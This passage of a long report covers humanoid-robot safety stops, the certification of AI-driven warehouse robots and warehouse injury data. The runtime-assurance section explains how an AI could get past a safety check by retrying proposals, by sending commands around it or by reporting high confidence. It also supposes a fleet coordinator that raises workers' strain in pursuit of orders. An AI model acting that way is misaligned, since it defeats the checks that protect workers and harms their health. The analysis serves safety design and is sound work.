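Ding and colleagues give a worst case of about 1.1 seconds, nearly nine tenths of which is the time the robot itself takes to stop. That total appears to assume a normal radio delay of 39 milliseconds. If a message is lost and the robot begins to stop only when the 192-millisecond limit expires, the steps add up to 1.27 seconds. The cell also has only one radio access point. In a large warehouse, a robot would switch between several, which could lengthen the delay.

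The robot's stopping time depends partly on where it is in its stride. It can slow down quickly when both feet are on the ground, but if one foot is in the air, it first has to put that foot down where it can support its weight. Braking harder may not help, because an abrupt halt can tip the robot over. The integrator therefore has to plan for the longest stopping time.

With the 30-millimetre light curtain from the example warehouse, an arm that stops in 0.5 seconds needs a separation distance of 928 millimetres. At 1.1 seconds the distance becomes

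1,600 mm/s × 1.1 s + 128 mm = 1,888 mm

This is longer than the cell's shorter side. At 1.27 seconds it would be about 2.2 metres.

The robot may also be walking towards the curtain. At 0.5 metres per second, it could cover up to another 0.55 metres in 1.1 seconds, bringing the total to about 2.4 metres. Ding and colleagues limit this added distance by restricting where the robot walks and how fast. If the robot might fall while stopping, a cautious integrator would also add its height, about 1.3 metres for the G1.

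### Twelve stops without a fall

The researchers also tested radio link failures while the robot was moving. They switched off the access point, disconnected an antenna, unplugged the network cable and stopped the safety controller, three times each. In all 12 trials the robot came to a balanced standstill in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds.

This shows that a humanoid can lose its connection without falling. But with only 12 successes, the failure rate could still be as high as about 22 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The slowest of these stops also took longer than the 1.1-second worst case. If someone crossed the curtain just as the connection failed, a stop of 1.3 seconds would require a separation distance of 2.2 metres.

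The full test plan has eight scenarios, including a person entering while the robot is walking, picking up the cube or putting it down. It calls for 20 to 30 trials of each, or at least ten if resources are short. Ding and colleagues left for a later study the stopping distance at different speeds, the rate of needless stops, the reliability of repeated restarts, and how much data the radio link can lose before it triggers a stop. They have not yet calculated a PFH for the sensors and controller actually installed. They also warn that a stop during handling may leave the workpiece in an unknown position.

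### Predicting whether a stop will succeed

A humanoid robot's ability to stop safely depends on what it is doing when the command arrives. In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to predict whether the robot can stop safely. The work came from Carnegie Mellon University and Siemens, and three of the researchers also took part in the Siemens cell study.

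They start with a fixed stopping program, which brings the robot to an upright stance with both feet on the ground and its arms in a set posture. For any state *x* of the robot, such as its position, joint angles and speeds, they define

V(x) = the probability that a stop begun in state *x* succeeds

A stop succeeds if the robot reaches the stance within a time limit without falling, hitting anything or exceeding a joint limit. A state counts as stoppable if V(x) is at least a chosen threshold, α. This test resembles the Simplex design's test for a recoverable state, but it uses a probability instead of a proof. Calculating V(x) exactly is impractical for a robot with 29 powered joints whose feet keep making and breaking contact with the floor, so the network estimates it.

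To train the network, the researchers recorded a G1 taking an object from a conveyor cart, carrying it and putting it down. They loaded the recorded states into a simulator, started the stopping program from each one and noted whether the stop succeeded. Most states are easy to classify, so their method, called PRISM, gathers more examples in the regions where the network makes large errors. In a simulated comparison, a network trained on 7,339 examples gathered with PRISM recognised 87.9 percent of the unsafe states, while one trained on 12,564 evenly sampled examples recognised 89.2 percent.

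The table shows how the monitor performed in several other tests, which used different training sets.

| Test | Unsafe states recognised | Safe states recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, balanced threshold | 94.1% | 93.6% |
| Simulation, cautious threshold | 99.4% | 62.1% |
| Simulation, ordinary floor friction | 88.8% | 91.9% |
| Simulation, higher floor friction | 74.7% | 91.5% |
| Five new runs of the real robot | 94.1% | 70.0% |

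In the real-robot test, the monitor missed about 6 percent of unsafe states and raised false alarms for 30 percent of safe ones. To avoid risking falls and collisions, the researchers determined which states were unsafe by replaying the recorded states in the simulator and stopping the robot there. The test therefore supports the monitor only to the extent that the simulator reproduces real stops accurately.

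In the friction test, the monitor missed one unsafe state in four on a floor with more grip. The robot's feet no longer slid a little on such a floor, and it could trip over their edges, a kind of failure the monitor had not learned to recognize. A new floor coating in a warehouse could have a similar effect.

The main danger in this task was collision rather than falling. The unsafe states typically occurred when the robot was standing still to pick up or put down the object, and its arms hit something while moving to their set posture. The stopping program did not account for the surroundings. A humanoid can therefore injure someone by stopping even if it keeps its balance.

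### Why the prediction is not a certificate

Sun and colleagues argue that recognising more than 99 percent of unsafe states satisfies SIL 2. The figure matches one SIL 2 scale in IEC 61508, which requires a function to fail on fewer than one in 100 demands. But that scale applies only to functions needed no more than once a year. For functions in frequent or continuous use, including most on machines, the standard uses the rate of dangerous failures per hour.

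If a robot enters an unsafe state once an hour and its monitor misses 0.6 percent of these states, the monitor will miss one about every 160 hours, whereas SIL 2 allows less than one dangerous failure in a million hours. A missed state is harmless unless someone needs the robot to stop at that moment, but the monitor's accuracy does not show how often that happens. SIL 2 also requires evidence about hardware faults and how the developers built the software. Five months later, Ding and colleagues concluded more cautiously that such a monitor can reduce the risk but does not by itself provide a certifiable argument about PFH or diagnostic coverage.

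Using the monitor only to request extra stops would avoid the problem on a wheeled robot but not on a walking one, where every extra stop brings some risk of a fall or a swinging arm. The monitor may be more useful for planning. When people are close, the AI could use the monitor's predictions to avoid states from which the robot cannot stop safely.

### A standard for robots that must balance

The standard intended to cover these robots, ISO 25785-1, is still a committee draft. It sets safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with "actively controlled stability", which need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. It covers legged robots and robots that balance on wheels, in workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. It leaves out robots that people ride, wear or steer continuously by remote control, as well as hazards from freezers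 and from dangerous loads such as acids or molten metal. A separate ISO draft for other industrial mobile robots excludes balancing machines and refers to 25785-1.

By June 2026 the draft had reached stage 30.20, when ISO opens the committee's consultation. *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, by Novanta, a supplier that belongs to the working group, dates the start of development to July 2025 and gives a three-year timeline. On that schedule, the standard would be published around the middle of 2028, after a wider round of comments and a final approval.

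Part 1 covers only the robot. Part 2 will cover its integration into a workplace, so publishing Part 1 alone would still leave integrators without requirements of their own. Novanta also says the group wants to define safety outcomes and let manufacturers choose how to achieve them. The standard might therefore specify what a stop must achieve, but not how to prove that a balancing program achieves it.

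China is drawing up its own standards. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots by 2028* (2026) describes a draft government plan that includes safety, testing and capability grades. In June, the government launched a programme to build the capacity to deploy humanoids on the scale of 10,000 units by the end of 2026, well before most of these standards are due.

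### Fences for now

Agility Robotics, for example, has had to design safety stops for its robot Digit without a standard. According to the company's *Built for the Real World*, the third generation had only a remote emergency stop. Agility then added an external safety controller, but the robot fell if it lost communication with the controller. Next, the company put a safety controller on board and added a category 1 stop. This stop keeps the motors powered until the robot can stop without falling, according to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*.

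Even so, every Digit in the field works behind barriers when its movement or stability could endanger employees. In September 2026 the company was operating at nine customer sites, according to Claims Journal. At one of them, a GXO warehouse in Georgia, Digit has moved more than 100,000 plastic containers from mobile robots onto conveyors, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (2026). A barrier effectively addresses the fail-passive gap if it is strong enough and far enough from the robot to contain a fall.

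Agility has also teamed up with FORT Robotics, which makes remote stop devices. Koetsier (2026), in *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One*, describes a pendant that lets a person stop a robot immediately, and systems that give the robot information from beyond its own sensors. FORT Robotics' *FORT Wireless E-Stop Pro* advertises a wearable device that sends "SIL 3-certified machine commands". This rating covers the command but, as in the Siemens cell, not what a walking robot does when it receives it.

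### Digit 5 and its claims

*Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a demonstration in which Digit 5, the model meant to work without barriers, dropped to its knees when a person came round a corner. Kneeling is a sensible response because it lowers the robot's center of gravity. If the robot can hold the posture without power, the safety controller can cut the power once it is kneeling, so the software would have to balance it only on the way down. The robot could also stay kneeling until help arrives, even after its 90-minute battery runs out.

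Some of Agility Robotics' public safety claims are better supported than others. The company says on a product page that Digit received approval on a customer's production line from a laboratory recognised by OSHA, the American workplace safety agency. The deployed Digits work behind barriers, so this approval does not show that people can safely work beside one without barriers. The page also lists standards that Digit is built to comply with, including ISO 13849 and ISO 10218, but this list is the manufacturer's own statement, not a certificate.

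Agility Robotics said of working near people that "we have solved it" in McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker*. Shortly before the launch of Digit 5, Agility said it was "aiming" for the same ability. Rocking Robots reported an earlier plan to release a functionally safe humanoid by the end of 2026, but Koetsier now says Digit 5 will ship in 2027. In November 2026, MoveTheNeedle.news still described the robot as under development.

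Digit also does not have an outside certificate yet. According to Quartz (2026), NVIDIA's inspection laboratory is to check Digit first, and TÜV Rheinland, TÜV SÜD and UL Solutions have accepted the laboratory as part of their certification processes. Those three companies still decide whether to certify the robot.

### What would settle the question

Testing many more stops would answer part of this question. If a humanoid makes one protective stop an hour and every fall counts as a dangerous failure, the three million failure-free hours needed to support PL d amount to three million stops without a fall. A simulator could run most of them, but only if enough real stops, on different floors and with different loads, confirm its results. The tests would have to trigger stops at every point in the robot's stride and include faults such as a failed motor or sensor. The computer that keeps the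 robot balanced would also need its own safety assessment.

A manufacturer could also reduce the danger from a fall. If a robot can kneel and stay there without power, the manufacturer mainly needs evidence that it can get down safely. A robot that always stays too far from people to fall on them may not need to stop as reliably, but then safety depends on detecting people early enough. Agility Robotics plans this kind of separation for Digit 5, which would use AI to detect people and share a space with them "at a safe distance".

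The first certificate for a humanoid that works without a fence may give a performance level for the whole stop, from detecting a person to reaching a posture that the robot can hold without power. That would show that a separate safety layer can protect people from walking robots too. If the certificate relies on distance alone, the dispute will be about whether anyone can certify the AI that detects people.

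## Does a safety check hold for any AI behind it?

Runtime assurance lets a warehouse operator replace the AI coordinator without recertifying the robots only if the trusted check works with any AI. In *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, a theory paper from September 2026, Wan, Xie and colleagues set out when it does. They call the AI a generator because it only generates proposals. The generator can be a neural network, a language model or even an attacker who sees the robot's true state and knows exactly what the check will accept. They prove that one check can hold for all of these, but that a common way of building checks fails.

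### How retries defeat a check

Suppose that a check tests one action at a time and wrongly admits 5 percent of unsafe actions. If the AI proposes one unsafe action and accepts the answer, the risk is 5 percent. But many planners propose another action whenever the check refuses one. If all the proposals are unsafe and the check's errors are independent, the chance that it admits at least one of *k* proposals is

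1 − (1 − 0.05)<sup>k</sup>

The chance that the check makes at least one mistake is 40 percent after 10 tries and 92 percent after 50. An AI can therefore get past the check by asking repeatedly, even if it isn't hostile.

The result depends on how the errors are related. In the paper's example, each action's safety depends on a different quantity, which the robot measures with separate noise, so each new proposal adds another chance of error. If a single faulty reading determined every answer, retrying would make no difference and the risk would stay at 5 percent. In the worst case, the errors never coincide, so the risks add up and reach 100 percent after 20 tries.

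A designer who doesn't know how the errors are related can limit the number of tries and make each test stricter. With at most 10 tries, an error rate of 0.5 percent per test keeps the total chance of an error at or below 5 percent. This is impractical for a robot that replans ten times a second, because it makes 36,000 proposals an hour even without retries.

### Certifying the whole set of actions

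Wan and colleagues propose to fix this by certifying all the allowed actions together. The check uses the sensor readings to determine the full set of actions it will allow, and the AI may choose only from that set. The designer has to show that the set is very unlikely to contain any unsafe action, and then it no longer matters how many times the AI tries.

The paper proves that, for the worst possible AI, the chance of carrying out an unsafe action equals the chance that the allowed set contains one. An AI can choose an unsafe action only if the set contains one, and whenever it does, some AI will choose it, so no weaker requirement would protect against every AI. In the example with 50 unsafe actions, the set contains at least one of them 92 percent of the time, so the check's real error rate is 92 percent.

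To build such a set, the check keeps track of every state that the sensors cannot rule out. For example, a person may be anywhere between 2.0 and 2.4 metres away. The check then allows only actions that are safe in all of those states, which here means assuming 2.0 metres. If it does this by a fixed calculation, the chance of a safety violation during the whole period of operation is at most

Γ + η

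Γ is the chance that the true state ever falls outside the range the check considers. η is the remaining risk from the design, such as a fallback failing. Neither depends on which AI proposes the actions.

The protective stop in the example warehouse works this way. While the scanner's field is clear, the safety controller allows any speed up to the limit, and when something enters the field, it allows only stopping. Repeated requests from the coordinator do not change this. Simplex and control barrier functions are also special cases of the theorem, in which the check has exact information about the robot's state.

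Designers can easily underestimate Γ. If a robot tracks 13 quantities, each with a 95 percent chance of lying within its range, and the errors are independent, the chance that all 13 do is only 51 percent. A designer who treated the combined ranges as 95 percent reliable would put the risk of at least one quantity falling outside its range at 5 percent instead of 49 percent.

### Other routes to the motors, and the fallback

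The guarantee also requires that all of the AI's commands to the motors pass through the safety check. The check can't limit any commands the AI sends directly.

The AI must not be able to loosen the check either. It can safely narrow the set of allowed actions by suggesting some of them. But if the check skips its calculation whenever the AI reports high confidence, an AI that always reports high confidence would have full control.

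Some safety filters for vision-language-action models depend on the AI they supervise. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) describes one that uses the model's internal attention to identify the object the robot is reaching for. This takes little compute and no retraining, but a replacement model would have different internals, so developers would have to find the right signals again and show that they were reliable.

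When the check allows no action, a fallback takes over, and engineers have to certify it separately. It must work from every state that the check lets the robot enter, which is difficult to achieve with walking robots. It must also remain safe however the AI uses it. Suppose that a robot's brakes fail dangerously once in 100 million stops. If the AI triggers one stop an hour, it causes 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour, well within the PL d limit. At one stop a second, the rate rises to 3.6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, which is 36 times the limit. The theorem requires η to cover every possible AI, so the designer would have to limit the number of stops, for instance by keeping the robot still after several in a row until someone resets it.

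If all these conditions hold, the operator can replace the AI, even mid-shift, without changing the technical safety argument, though the law may impose other requirements. A worse AI will get less done because the check will reject more of its proposals.

The proof covers one check on one path to the motors. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that several checks on separate channels would need a new analysis. A warehouse with 40 robots has at least 40 checks, so the proof doesn't directly cover a worker caught between two robots. The proof also covers only the dangers the designers specified. For example, a check on only distance and speed would let a robot bring bleach to a bench where someone is using acid.

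### What the sensors cannot tell apart

Suppose that a robot is approaching a blind corner. If the aisle beyond it is empty, full speed is safe. If a worker is standing there, it is not, but the sensor readings may look almost the same. Wan and colleagues prove that any check must then satisfy

ᾱ + β + δ ≥ 1

- ᾱ is the highest permitted chance that, with the worker there, the allowed set contains an unsafe action.
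- β is the highest permitted chance that, with the aisle empty, the check refuses full speed.
- δ is how much the sensor readings differ between the two situations. It is the largest difference in probability that any group of possible readings can have, from 0 if the readings give no clue to 1 if they always reveal the answer.

Take δ = 0.1 and ᾱ = 0.001. With the worker there, the check may allow full speed at most 0.1 percent of the time. The readings that lead it to do so can be at most 10 percentage points more common when the aisle is empty, so it can allow full speed in an empty aisle at most 10.1 percent of the time. It has to refuse the rest:

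β ≥ 1 − 0.001 − 0.1 = 0.899

The check therefore rejects a perfectly safe action about 90 percent of the time. The table gives the result for other values of δ, with ᾱ still at 0.001.

| Difference in readings, δ | Safe actions the check must refuse |
|---|---|
| 0 | at least 99.9% |
| 0.1 | at least 89.9% |
| 0.5 | at least 49.9% |
| 0.9 | at least 9.9% |
| 0.99 | at least 0.9% |

No algorithm can improve on these figures with the same readings. A ceiling camera with a view round the corner would raise δ. Otherwise, the designer can fence off the aisle so that nobody can be in it, or the robot can choose an action that is safe in both situations, such as moving round the corner at 0.3 metres per second. If no such action exists, the fallback has to take over.

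An experiment with a real robot arm shows how much the choice of sensor matters. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, had the arm hold a pan of wax on a hotplate. A learned filter was supposed to lift the pan before the wax passed 72°C. With only a colour camera, the filter failed in 85 percent of 20 trials, because colour reveals little about temperature. With an infrared camera as well, it never failed. (Twenty successes are still compatible with a failure rate of up to 14 percent, at 95 percent confidence.)

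In a second experiment, the arm tilted an opaque bottle filled with rice. The colour-only system rated a spill as unlikely for more than half of the movements that caused one. With a touch sensor on the gripper, it made this mistake only once in 50 trials.

Sensors that can distinguish two particular situations may still be unable to show that an action is safe. Suppose a robot can measure its load's weight but not its height, and a fast turn is safe only if the load is neither too heavy nor too tall. The robot can tell a heavy, tall load from a light, low one, but it can't certify the turn, because a load of any weight might be tall enough to tip.

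Wan, Du and colleagues (2026) analyse this problem in *Observation Design for Certified Control Authority*, using a constructed model of an industrial machine. In one case, about eight measurements were enough to test whether the machine was breaking a limit, but no number of measurements could certify the action that depended on it. Shifting 0.23 percent of the measuring effort to another sensor made certification possible with 127 measurements. These numbers are illustrative and don't come from a real plant.

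### Filters calibrated on one AI

A fixed calculation can use a laser scanner's readings to find distance, but many dangers in handling objects have no simple formula, so researchers train filters to recognise them. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) describes conformal calibration, a common way to limit a learned filter's errors. The filter gives each proposed action a danger score. Developers score unsafe actions that they kept out of training, then set the threshold so that only a chosen share of them would pass. To support a miss rate of one in 1,000, they need at least 999 such actions.

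The method works even with a poor filter, which meets the same limit by refusing more safe actions. To calculate how many safe actions a filter must refuse, Mootz and colleagues sort the recorded actions into groups that look alike to the filter. If the filter makes one decision per group, it can catch every recorded unsafe action only by refusing each group that contains one, including any safe actions in it. In a visual navigation task, they compared three designs at the same permitted miss rate. The design with a separate network trained only on safety labels refused the fewest safe actions and let the planner reach the most goals, which is some evidence for keeping the check separate from the AI.

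However, the calibration holds only if the unsafe actions that occur in use resemble those in the collection, and a new AI may make different mistakes. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) notes that a threshold calibrated for one control policy isn't directly valid for the next. People's behaviour can also change. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) gives the example of a pedestrian who reacts to the robot's new behaviour, so the old safety margin no longer fits. Both papers propose corrections, but developers then have to account for how much changes under the new policy. An operator who wants to install any AI without new tests can't rely on this kind of calibration.

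### Predicting danger and backing away

SafeLoop is a learned safety layer that developers can wrap around an existing vision-language-action model without changing the model. Lou, Zhang and colleagues (2026, *SafeLoop*) trained it to predict hazards to the robot's body, such as collisions and getting stuck, and hazards to objects, such as drops and topples. About once a second, it lets the robot continue, saves the robot's current posture as a safe point, or returns the robot to an earlier safe point, from which the AI tries again.

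The researchers tested it on 24 simulated tasks, with 16 runs each, and three real tasks, with 25 runs each. Overall, it reduced hazards by about 70 percent with little effect on task success. With the model π0, the share of simulated runs with a body hazard fell from 20.8 to 5.2 percent, and the share with an object hazard fell from 30.2 to 6.8 percent. On the real robot, hazards fell by about 78 percent on average.

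Backing away before retrying made a large difference. When the system drew a new action without backing away first, 16.6 percent of runs still had a body hazard. When it stopped at each predicted hazard instead of retrying, the robot completed almost none of its tasks.

Even with SafeLoop, π0 had a body hazard in about 20 of 384 simulated runs and an object hazard in about 26. The system predicts that its saved postures are low-risk, but nobody has proved them safe, and returning to one can't undo damage to an object the robot has already dropped. Moving to the real robot also required retraining the hazard predictor on new labelled images. SafeLoop worked with three AI models, but that is far from a guarantee that it would work with every model.

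### Detecting danger and choosing a safe action

A filter may recognise a dangerous situation without being able to identify a safe action. *Detecting Is Not Choosing* (Bolla, November 2026) separated these two abilities in a simulation. At each step, the AI proposed half a second of movement. The filter tried this out in an exact copy of the simulation and, if it led to a violation, tried 15 alternatives and chose the one with the fewest violations. Violations included pushing a bystander object more than 5 millimetres and exerting more than 200 newtons of force. If every alternative was unsafe, the filter could also lift the arm by about 2 centimetres.

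This filter had perfect foresight, and it raised the share of safe runs by 11.5 to 30.8 percentage points, depending on the model and the tasks. On one set of long tasks, the share rose from 70.5 to 94.0 percent with the model π0.5 and from 40.4 to 63.4 percent with π0-FAST. The same filter therefore left 6 percent of runs unsafe with one AI and 37 percent with the other. This result is consistent with the theorem, which requires a certified fallback. When this filter had no safe action, it carried out the least bad one instead.

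Bolla then replaced the perfect foresight with learned critics, networks that score how dangerous an action is. When the critics compared a safe and an unsafe action from different moments, they gave the unsafe one the higher score 78 to 86 percent of the time. When both actions came from the same moment, they did so only 55 to 56 percent of the time, barely above chance. A critic that wasn't given the proposed action still scored 86 percent on the first test. The critics had mostly learned to recognise dangerous moments, which doesn't help a robot decide what to do next.

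Small errors in perception also made the filter much less effective. When the object positions it received were typically off by 3.18 millimetres, it lost 70 percent of its benefit on one set of tasks and 34 percent on another.

More retries helped little. On the simpler tasks, in 43 percent of the cases where π0.5's first proposal was unsafe, none of 64 proposals was safe. Trying the lifting movements straight away, without ranking alternatives, recovered most of the benefit, which supports the traditional preference for a simple, reliable fallback. The filter was also too slow for a real robot, because it took 5 to 8 seconds to find an alternative and the robot needed a decision every quarter of a second.

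### Safety rules written in words

An operator might prefer typing "avoid the wine bottle" to training a new filter for every rule. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, trained a filter to follow such instructions. They tested it in simulation, with 50 scenes per task and a simple controller that ignored the rule. One version received the exact positions of the objects, and the other relied on camera images.

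| | No filter | Exact positions | Camera images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placing a block: runs with a forbidden collision | 76% | 46% | 46% |
| Placing a block: runs completed | 100% | 60% | 40% |
| Wiping a table: runs with a forbidden collision | 84% | 48% | 72% |
| Wiping a table: share of dirt removed | 62% | 9% | 6% |

The filter did respond to the wording. In a separate test, the controller steered towards one object at a time. The robot hit the forbidden object in 26 percent of the block-placing runs but touched a permitted one in 74 percent. With objects that the filter had not seen in training, it hit the forbidden one in 52 percent of the block-placing runs. In the wiping task, collisions with the forbidden object rose from 38 percent with familiar objects to 56 percent with unseen ones.

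Missing depth information was the main cause of failure. When the arm and an object overlapped in the image, the filter couldn't determine whether they were touching. The version in the table also took about 220 milliseconds per decision, over four times the 50 milliseconds available. A simpler version took 43 milliseconds and avoided collisions about as well, but completed fewer of the camera-based stacking tasks.

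Tabbara and colleagues also tested how well eleven vision-language models could judge from images whether a robot had broken a rule. The most accurate overall, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, detected only 56.4 percent of the violations.

Filters that calculate distances don't have to learn what each rule means. *VLPSA* (2026) describes one that protects the robot's whole body and works with existing vision-language-action models without retraining them. The filter improved collision avoidance in every case, although it hindered some tasks and couldn't account properly for objects hidden from its cameras.

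### How far these rates are from PL d

With SafeLoop, π0 had 0.22 hazardous events per 1,000 steps, or about 16 an hour at 20 steps a second. PL d allows fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours.

The two figures measure different things, because many of SafeLoop's events were dropped or toppled objects that would hurt nobody, and a performance level is based on the rate of failures of the safety function, not accidents. But even if only one event in 1,000 could injure someone, the rate of such events would be 0.016 an hour, 16,000 times the PL d limit.

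Calibration doesn't bring learned filters up to PL d either. If an AI proposes one unsafe action an hour, a filter has to miss fewer than one in a million of them to stay within PL d. Conformal calibration would need at least 999,999 examples of unsafe actions to support that miss rate, all resembling the mistakes of the AI in use. Learned filters can still prevent a lot of damage when added to a certified stop, but none of these results would justify removing the stop.

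### Testing with an AI that tries to defeat the check

Engineers can test the theorem's prediction on real robots. If the sensors, the check and the fallback stay the same, the rate at which the check admits unsafe actions should stay below the calculated limit, whichever AI directs the robot. A convincing test would run the same check with many different AI models, including one trained to find unsafe actions that the check admits, because that AI would expose weaknesses much faster than ordinary use. If it pushed the error rate clearly above the limit, the installation would not meet the theorem's conditions.

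Failed attempts to defeat the check would not by themselves prove that it meets PL d. The company would still need evidence about rare sensor and brake failures, which could require three million hours of operation without a dangerous failure. But if the check is independent of the AI, hours logged before the AI was replaced would still count. A fleet of 1,000 robots could install a new coordinator every month and still complete the hours in six months, provided that the robots met people often enough for those hours to count as evidence.

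The integrator can also estimate δ for a particular building by repeatedly recording the sensor readings at each blind corner, both with and without a test dummy behind the rack. If the two sets of readings hardly differ, the robot needs a better view or a lower speed there, however good the AI is.

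## What do injury records show about robots in warehouses?

The safety functions that assessors certify mostly keep robots from hitting or crushing people. But the injuries that become more common when warehouses use robots are mainly strains and sprains, which protective stops can't prevent.

### Robotic and conventional sites at Amazon

Most of the evidence comes from Amazon, which runs warehouses with and without robots and has to report injuries at both to OSHA, the workplace safety agency. *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory* (Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran, 2025) found 40 percent fewer severe injuries and 77 percent more non-severe ones at the sites with robots. The data covered more than 140 American warehouses from 2016 to 2020 (Such Science, *Warehouse Robots Cut Serious Injuries but Drive up Minor Ones, Study Finds*). Severe injuries, such as broken bones, were those that made people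 miss work. The non-severe ones were sprains, strains and repetitive motion problems, after which workers often moved to lighter duties (George Mason University, *Warehouse automation hasn't made workers safer*, 2025).

Earlier investigations seem to contradict the finding on severe injuries. Reveal, an investigative news outlet, found a 50 percent higher rate of serious injuries at Amazon's robotic sites, according to Engadget. The Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of labour unions, calculated 7.9 serious injuries per 100 workers at those sites in 2019. OnLabor reports that this was more than 54 percent above the rate at Amazon's other sites. Amazon replies that its robotic sites had lower rates in 2022.

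| Comparison | Period | Injuries counted | Robotic sites compared with conventional ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reveal | 2016–2019 | Missed work or lighter duties | 50% higher |
| Strategic Organizing Center | 2019 | Missed work or lighter duties | Over 54% higher |
| Burtch and colleagues | 2016–2020 | Missed work | 40% lower |
| Burtch and colleagues | 2016–2020 | No missed work | 77% higher |
| Amazon | 2022 | Missed work | Lower |
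| Amazon | 2022 | All that US rules require employers to record | Lower |

Much of the disagreement comes from the word "serious", because Reveal and the union coalition included injuries that led only to lighter duties. Let *s* be the share of non-severe injuries at conventional sites. The percentages from Burtch and colleagues then imply that the total at robotic sites differs by

0.77s − 0.40(1 − s) = 1.17s − 0.40

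Robotic sites have more injuries in total if light-duty cases make up more than 34 percent of injuries at conventional sites, and 50 percent more if they make up 77 percent. The Nation (2024) cites an analysis that found 5.1 light-duty injuries per 100 Amazon workers, and Claims Journal (2023) reports 6.9 injuries of all kinds per 100 in 2022. Light-duty cases therefore probably make up around three quarters of Amazon's injuries. The share may be somewhat lower at conventional sites, but it is likely to be well above 34 percent. Robotic sites could therefore have had more injuries overall, even if fewer of them kept people at home.

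Amazon's comparison matches the findings of Burtch and colleagues on injuries that cause missed work, but not on total injuries. Conditions may have improved after 2020, or the sites may differ in other ways. Amazon's conventional warehouses often handle bulky goods that its shelf-carrying robots cannot, and heavy goods injure people with or without robots. The difference in goods could also explain part of the 40 percent difference in severe injuries.

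The newest figures don't settle whether robots affect injury rates, because they don't separate warehouses with robots from those without. Amazon calls its critics' findings flawed and outdated. It says its worldwide rate of recorded injuries has fallen by 43 percent since 2019, and its rate of injuries causing missed work by 70 percent, according to InternetUA's *Amazon нарощує парк роботів і планує подвоїти кількість роботизованих рук* (2026). The Strategic Organizing Center, a union coalition, found in *Failure to Deliver* (2025) that Amazon's American rate of serious injuries in 2024 was still nearly twice that of other warehouse companies.

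Both claims can be true, since one is about changes at Amazon over time and the other compares it with competitors. A rate based on missed work also falls when an employer gives injured workers lighter duties instead of sending them home. According to Supply Chain Dive, Amazon objects that the reporting categories are subjective and that competitors use different codes, and it has attributed its high rates to diligent reporting.

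### How robots can cause more strains

A picker in a conventional warehouse walks between shelves, pulls a heavy cart and reaches for items. When robots bring the shelves, the picker stands at one station and mostly reaches, but the movements are faster and more repetitive. In online posts that Burtch and colleagues analysed, workers at robotic sites called the job less exhausting but described targets that were sometimes two or three times as high.

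Suppose a picker handles 100 items an hour with a cart and 250 at a station. In a ten-hour shift, reaches rise from 1,000 to 2,500. Each reach may be easier, but the shoulder has less time to recover, and walking no longer breaks up the reaching.

Burtch and colleagues attribute at least part of the increase in non-severe injuries to this faster pace. The increase was sharpest in busy periods such as Prime Day. The Strategic Organizing Center found that injuries at Amazon warehouses rose by as much as 59 percent during the peak periods of 2023, but busy periods can also bring longer shifts and inexperienced staff.

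The type of robot matters too. For *Unfulfilled*, Kowalski (2025) surveyed 1,506 workers at 16 warehouses of another American retailer. The goods and jobs were the same at every site, but some sites used robots, others conveyors and others hand-pulled carts. Workers at robotic sites reported physical demands similar to those at cart sites, even though a loaded cart weighed hundreds of pounds. At the robotic sites, people at fixed stations reported higher demands than people who walked with a mobile robot. The survey did not measure injuries, but its results make confinement to a station a plausible cause of strain.

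An AI coordinator can affect both pace and repetition, because it decides how soon the next shelf arrives and which items the picker must lift. It could alternate high and low shelves or slow deliveries late in a shift. If its only objective is to complete more orders, it could do the opposite without triggering a single protective stop. The study by Burtch and colleagues cannot show which has happened, because its data end in 2020, before Amazon introduced DeepFleet. Project Eluna, an AI system that helps warehouse operators make decisions, followed in October 2025 (Greenawalt, 2025, *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna*).

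### Deaths and severe injuries

Robots seldom kill people at work. *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) reports 41 confirmed deaths in 26 years, found by searching the federal census of fatal work injuries for words such as "robot" and "driverless". Stationary robots accounted for 34 of the deaths and mobile robots for seven. Thirty-two of the deaths occurred in manufacturing.

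At least 24 of the 41 deaths happened during maintenance. The descriptions specify the task in 17 of these, and in 12 of those 17 it was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting. Such work takes people past the fences and light curtains that protect other workers. In one case, a robot's arm struck a worker who had entered a die-casting cell without shutting it down. In another, a moulding machine started a cycle while a worker was on top of its robot looking for tools.

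In the cases Layne describes individually, nobody had properly cut the robot's power and locked it off. The usual safeguard is lockout, in which the person doing the work locks the power switch in the off position and keeps the key.

Employers must report a nonfatal injury to OSHA when someone loses an eye, has an amputation or goes into hospital. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders, Şener and Chen, 2024) found 77 robot accidents in these reports from 2015 to 2022, 54 involving stationary robots and 23 involving mobile ones. It recommends guards, measures to reduce finger amputations, and collision avoidance that can detect individual hands and feet. Employers filed 70,206 severe injury reports between 2015 and 2021, according to Electrical Contractor, so robots were involved in only about 0.1 percent. The reports leave out most of the injuries that increased at Amazon, such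 as strained shoulders, because these rarely put anyone in hospital.

Compensation claims include more minor injuries. Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026), in *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, identified 1,076 claims, 85 percent of which involved a week or less off work. Contact with objects or equipment caused 58 percent of the injuries, overexertion 21 percent, and falls, slips and trips 11 percent. In one case, a man reached under an automated vehicle for a safety switch and a wheel ran over his hand.

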